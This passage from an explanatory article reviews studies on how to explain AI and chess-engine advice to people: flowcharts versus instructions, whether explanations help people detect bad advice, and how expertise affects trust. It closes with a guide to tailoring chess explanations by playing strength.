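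The tips stayed on the screen, so the experiment didn't test whether people could manage without them. But players who saw the program's tip also adopted parts of the best strategy that it didn't mention, which suggests they learned more than one instruction.

### Flowcharts and step-by-step instructions

Some strategies take more than one sentence to explain. Falk Lieder's research group used a planning game to test ways of describing such strategies. Players pay to reveal the rewards along several routes, then choose a route. The best strategy is to look at the distant rewards first, because they vary most, and to stop looking once the highest possible reward turns up.

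*Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* (2020) used a program to turn such strategies into flowcharts. In one experiment, a flowchart raised the median expected score from 43% to 67% of the best strategy's score, but only about a quarter of the people given the flowchart followed the strategy in more than 80% of their clicks.

A practical drawback of this kind of flowchart is that the person must first think of a click and then work through the questions to see whether the strategy allows it. Becker, Skirzyński and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting human decision-making with AI-generated decision aids*, compared such a flowchart with instructions for what to do first and when to move on. In groups of 21, people given the instructions made 85% of their clicks correctly and took 21 seconds per round, while people given the flowchart made 69% correctly and took 32 seconds. The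 groups' expected scores did not differ significantly.

This experiment used coloured labels in place of planning terms and told people only to follow the directions, so it measured how easy the text was to follow, not whether anyone understood the strategy. The researchers also wrote these instructions by hand. In a second experiment, with 109 people, a program wrote the instructions for planning a cheap road trip and choosing a mortgage. People could ignore the instructions, but those who received them made significantly better choices than those without help.

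The Fischer endgame shows how the two forms might differ in chess. With a flowchart, the player might ask of each king move, "Can I take the opposition next turn?" An instruction would read, "Look at White's king moves to b5 and c5. Then choose the square from which you can face the king after either one." With the instruction, a beginner knows where to start. Whether it would work better in chess remains untested, and Becker and colleagues acknowledge that some strategies may be too complex to describe in words.

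### When the advice is wrong

An explanation could help a player notice bad advice, or it could make all advice more convincing. A trial in which the advice is nearly always right can't distinguish the two. Suppose players accept 70% of good advice and 50% of bad advice without explanations, and 85% and 65% with them. The explanations have made players accept more advice of both kinds, but players are no better at telling good from bad.

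| Share of advice that is good | Average gain without explanations | Average gain with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.6 points | 5.5 points |
| 50% | 1.0 point | 1.0 point |
| 20% | −2.6 points | −3.5 points |

In the first row, the explanations look helpful even though they only persuade. The chess trials above resemble this row because the recommended moves came from a strong engine, a published book or experienced researchers. The trials show that specific reasons can improve play, but not that those reasons help anyone reject a bad move.

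The kitchen game gives some evidence about how people judge advice, although its tips came without reasons. In the harder version, the experienced players' tip was "Server should cook once", which is wrong. New players followed it more often than the correct tip because it fitted what they already believed. Compliance with the correct tip more than doubled over four rounds as people tried it and saw the results. One player wrote, "I ignored the tip at first, but later I used the tip". The players' caution made them less likely to follow the better advice until they had tested it.

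Studies in other settings disagree about whether explaining advice helps people use it well. *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (2024), which tested an adviser for the negotiation game Diplomacy, reports that even novices did not follow its suggestions blindly. It also cites studies from other fields, some in which explanations improved decisions and others in which people relied on wrong explanations. Explanations may also have little effect because people don't read them carefully. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports an online experiment in which many participants spent little time on the explanations.

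Experts seem to need more persuading than novices. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in Trusting and Following Explainable AI*, Bayer, Gimpel and Markgraf (2022) report an online experiment in which people with more expertise trusted an AI adviser less. They conclude that explanations are vital for experts but may be overrated for novices. Their conclusion concerns trust and whether people follow advice, so it doesn't conflict with Das and Chernova's result. A novice who would have accepted the move anyway can still learn from the reason for it.

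An informal game called Deception Chess tests the problem of bad advice more directly. In *Deception chess*, LordWilmgaddark invited inexperienced players to face a medium-strength engine with advice from three stronger players, two of whom would secretly try to make them lose. *Deception Chess*, a post about the first game, describes a match against the engine Komodo 12. A single game can't show how often people detect bad advice. The format also lets the honest adviser object to the other two, an advantage that a review tool doesn't give the player.

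A proper trial would show players a mix of good moves and tempting mistakes, each with or without a reason. A human-move model could supply the mistakes. If reasons help players judge advice, players given reasons should accept more of the good moves and fewer of the mistakes than players given none. Until someone runs such a trial, a sensible precaution is to give reasons that a player can check on the board. A beginner can see whether a knight on c7 attacks both the king and the queen, but not whether White's pieces are "better coordinated".

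### A guide by playing strength

Barthelemy recommends simpler guidance for beginners and intermediate players but did not test it. The guide below combines results from the trials with judgment, and its last column shows how much support each row has.

| | Novice | Club player | Master | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Vocabulary** | Pieces, squares and one chess term, shown on the board | Ordinary chess terms | Technical terms, or none if the idea has no name | Specific reasons beat empty ones, but no trial varied the vocabulary |
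| **Replies covered** | The likeliest reply, and one warning if needed | Two or three | As many as the player wants to explore | Not tested separately with people |
| **Length** | One or two sentences | A short paragraph | Mostly variations, with a comment where they differ | Not tested separately |
| **Rules or examples** | One instruction, then several similar puzzles | A rule and the conditions under which it fails | Examples, and a chance to try other moves | Instructions tested outside chess, examples tested on four grandmasters without a control group |

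**A novice** facing the puzzle with the knight on d5 might read: "Take the knight with your queen. If Black's queen takes yours, move your knight to c7. It attacks the king and queen together, so you win the queen back and stay a knight ahead." The last sentence matters most because it gives the kind of concrete result that Das and Chernova's most successful group received. The program should then offer other positions with a knight fork. If the game contained five mistakes, it should explain the most serious one and leave the rest for later.

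For **a club player**, the explanation can use the word "fork" instead of describing one, which leaves room to explain why the fork is possible. Black's queen guards c7 from d7, and recapturing on d5 draws it away. The explanation should add that if Black doesn't recapture, White has already won a knight and can exchange queens. A player who knows both points can look for the same idea in other games. The explanation could also contrast the right move with the player's own, as in the exercise experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, though nobody has tested that method with chess players.

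**A master** needs no explanation of this puzzle, so the space is better used for a quiet move, such as the bishop move to g5 in the grandmaster trial. A useful comment on that move would show the queen sacrifice with Black's pawn on h6 and then on h7, so that the master can see why it works only when the pawn is on h6. The master should also be able to enter a different move and see the engine's reply, as Schut and colleagues suggested.

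These levels are only a starting point, because a rating doesn't show which ideas a player knows. In Shymanski and colleagues' trial, whether people called themselves beginners, intermediates or experts didn't predict their scores. A program could instead begin with a puzzle on the same idea. If the player solves it, the short version is enough. If not, the program can show the longer one and then try again with a new position.
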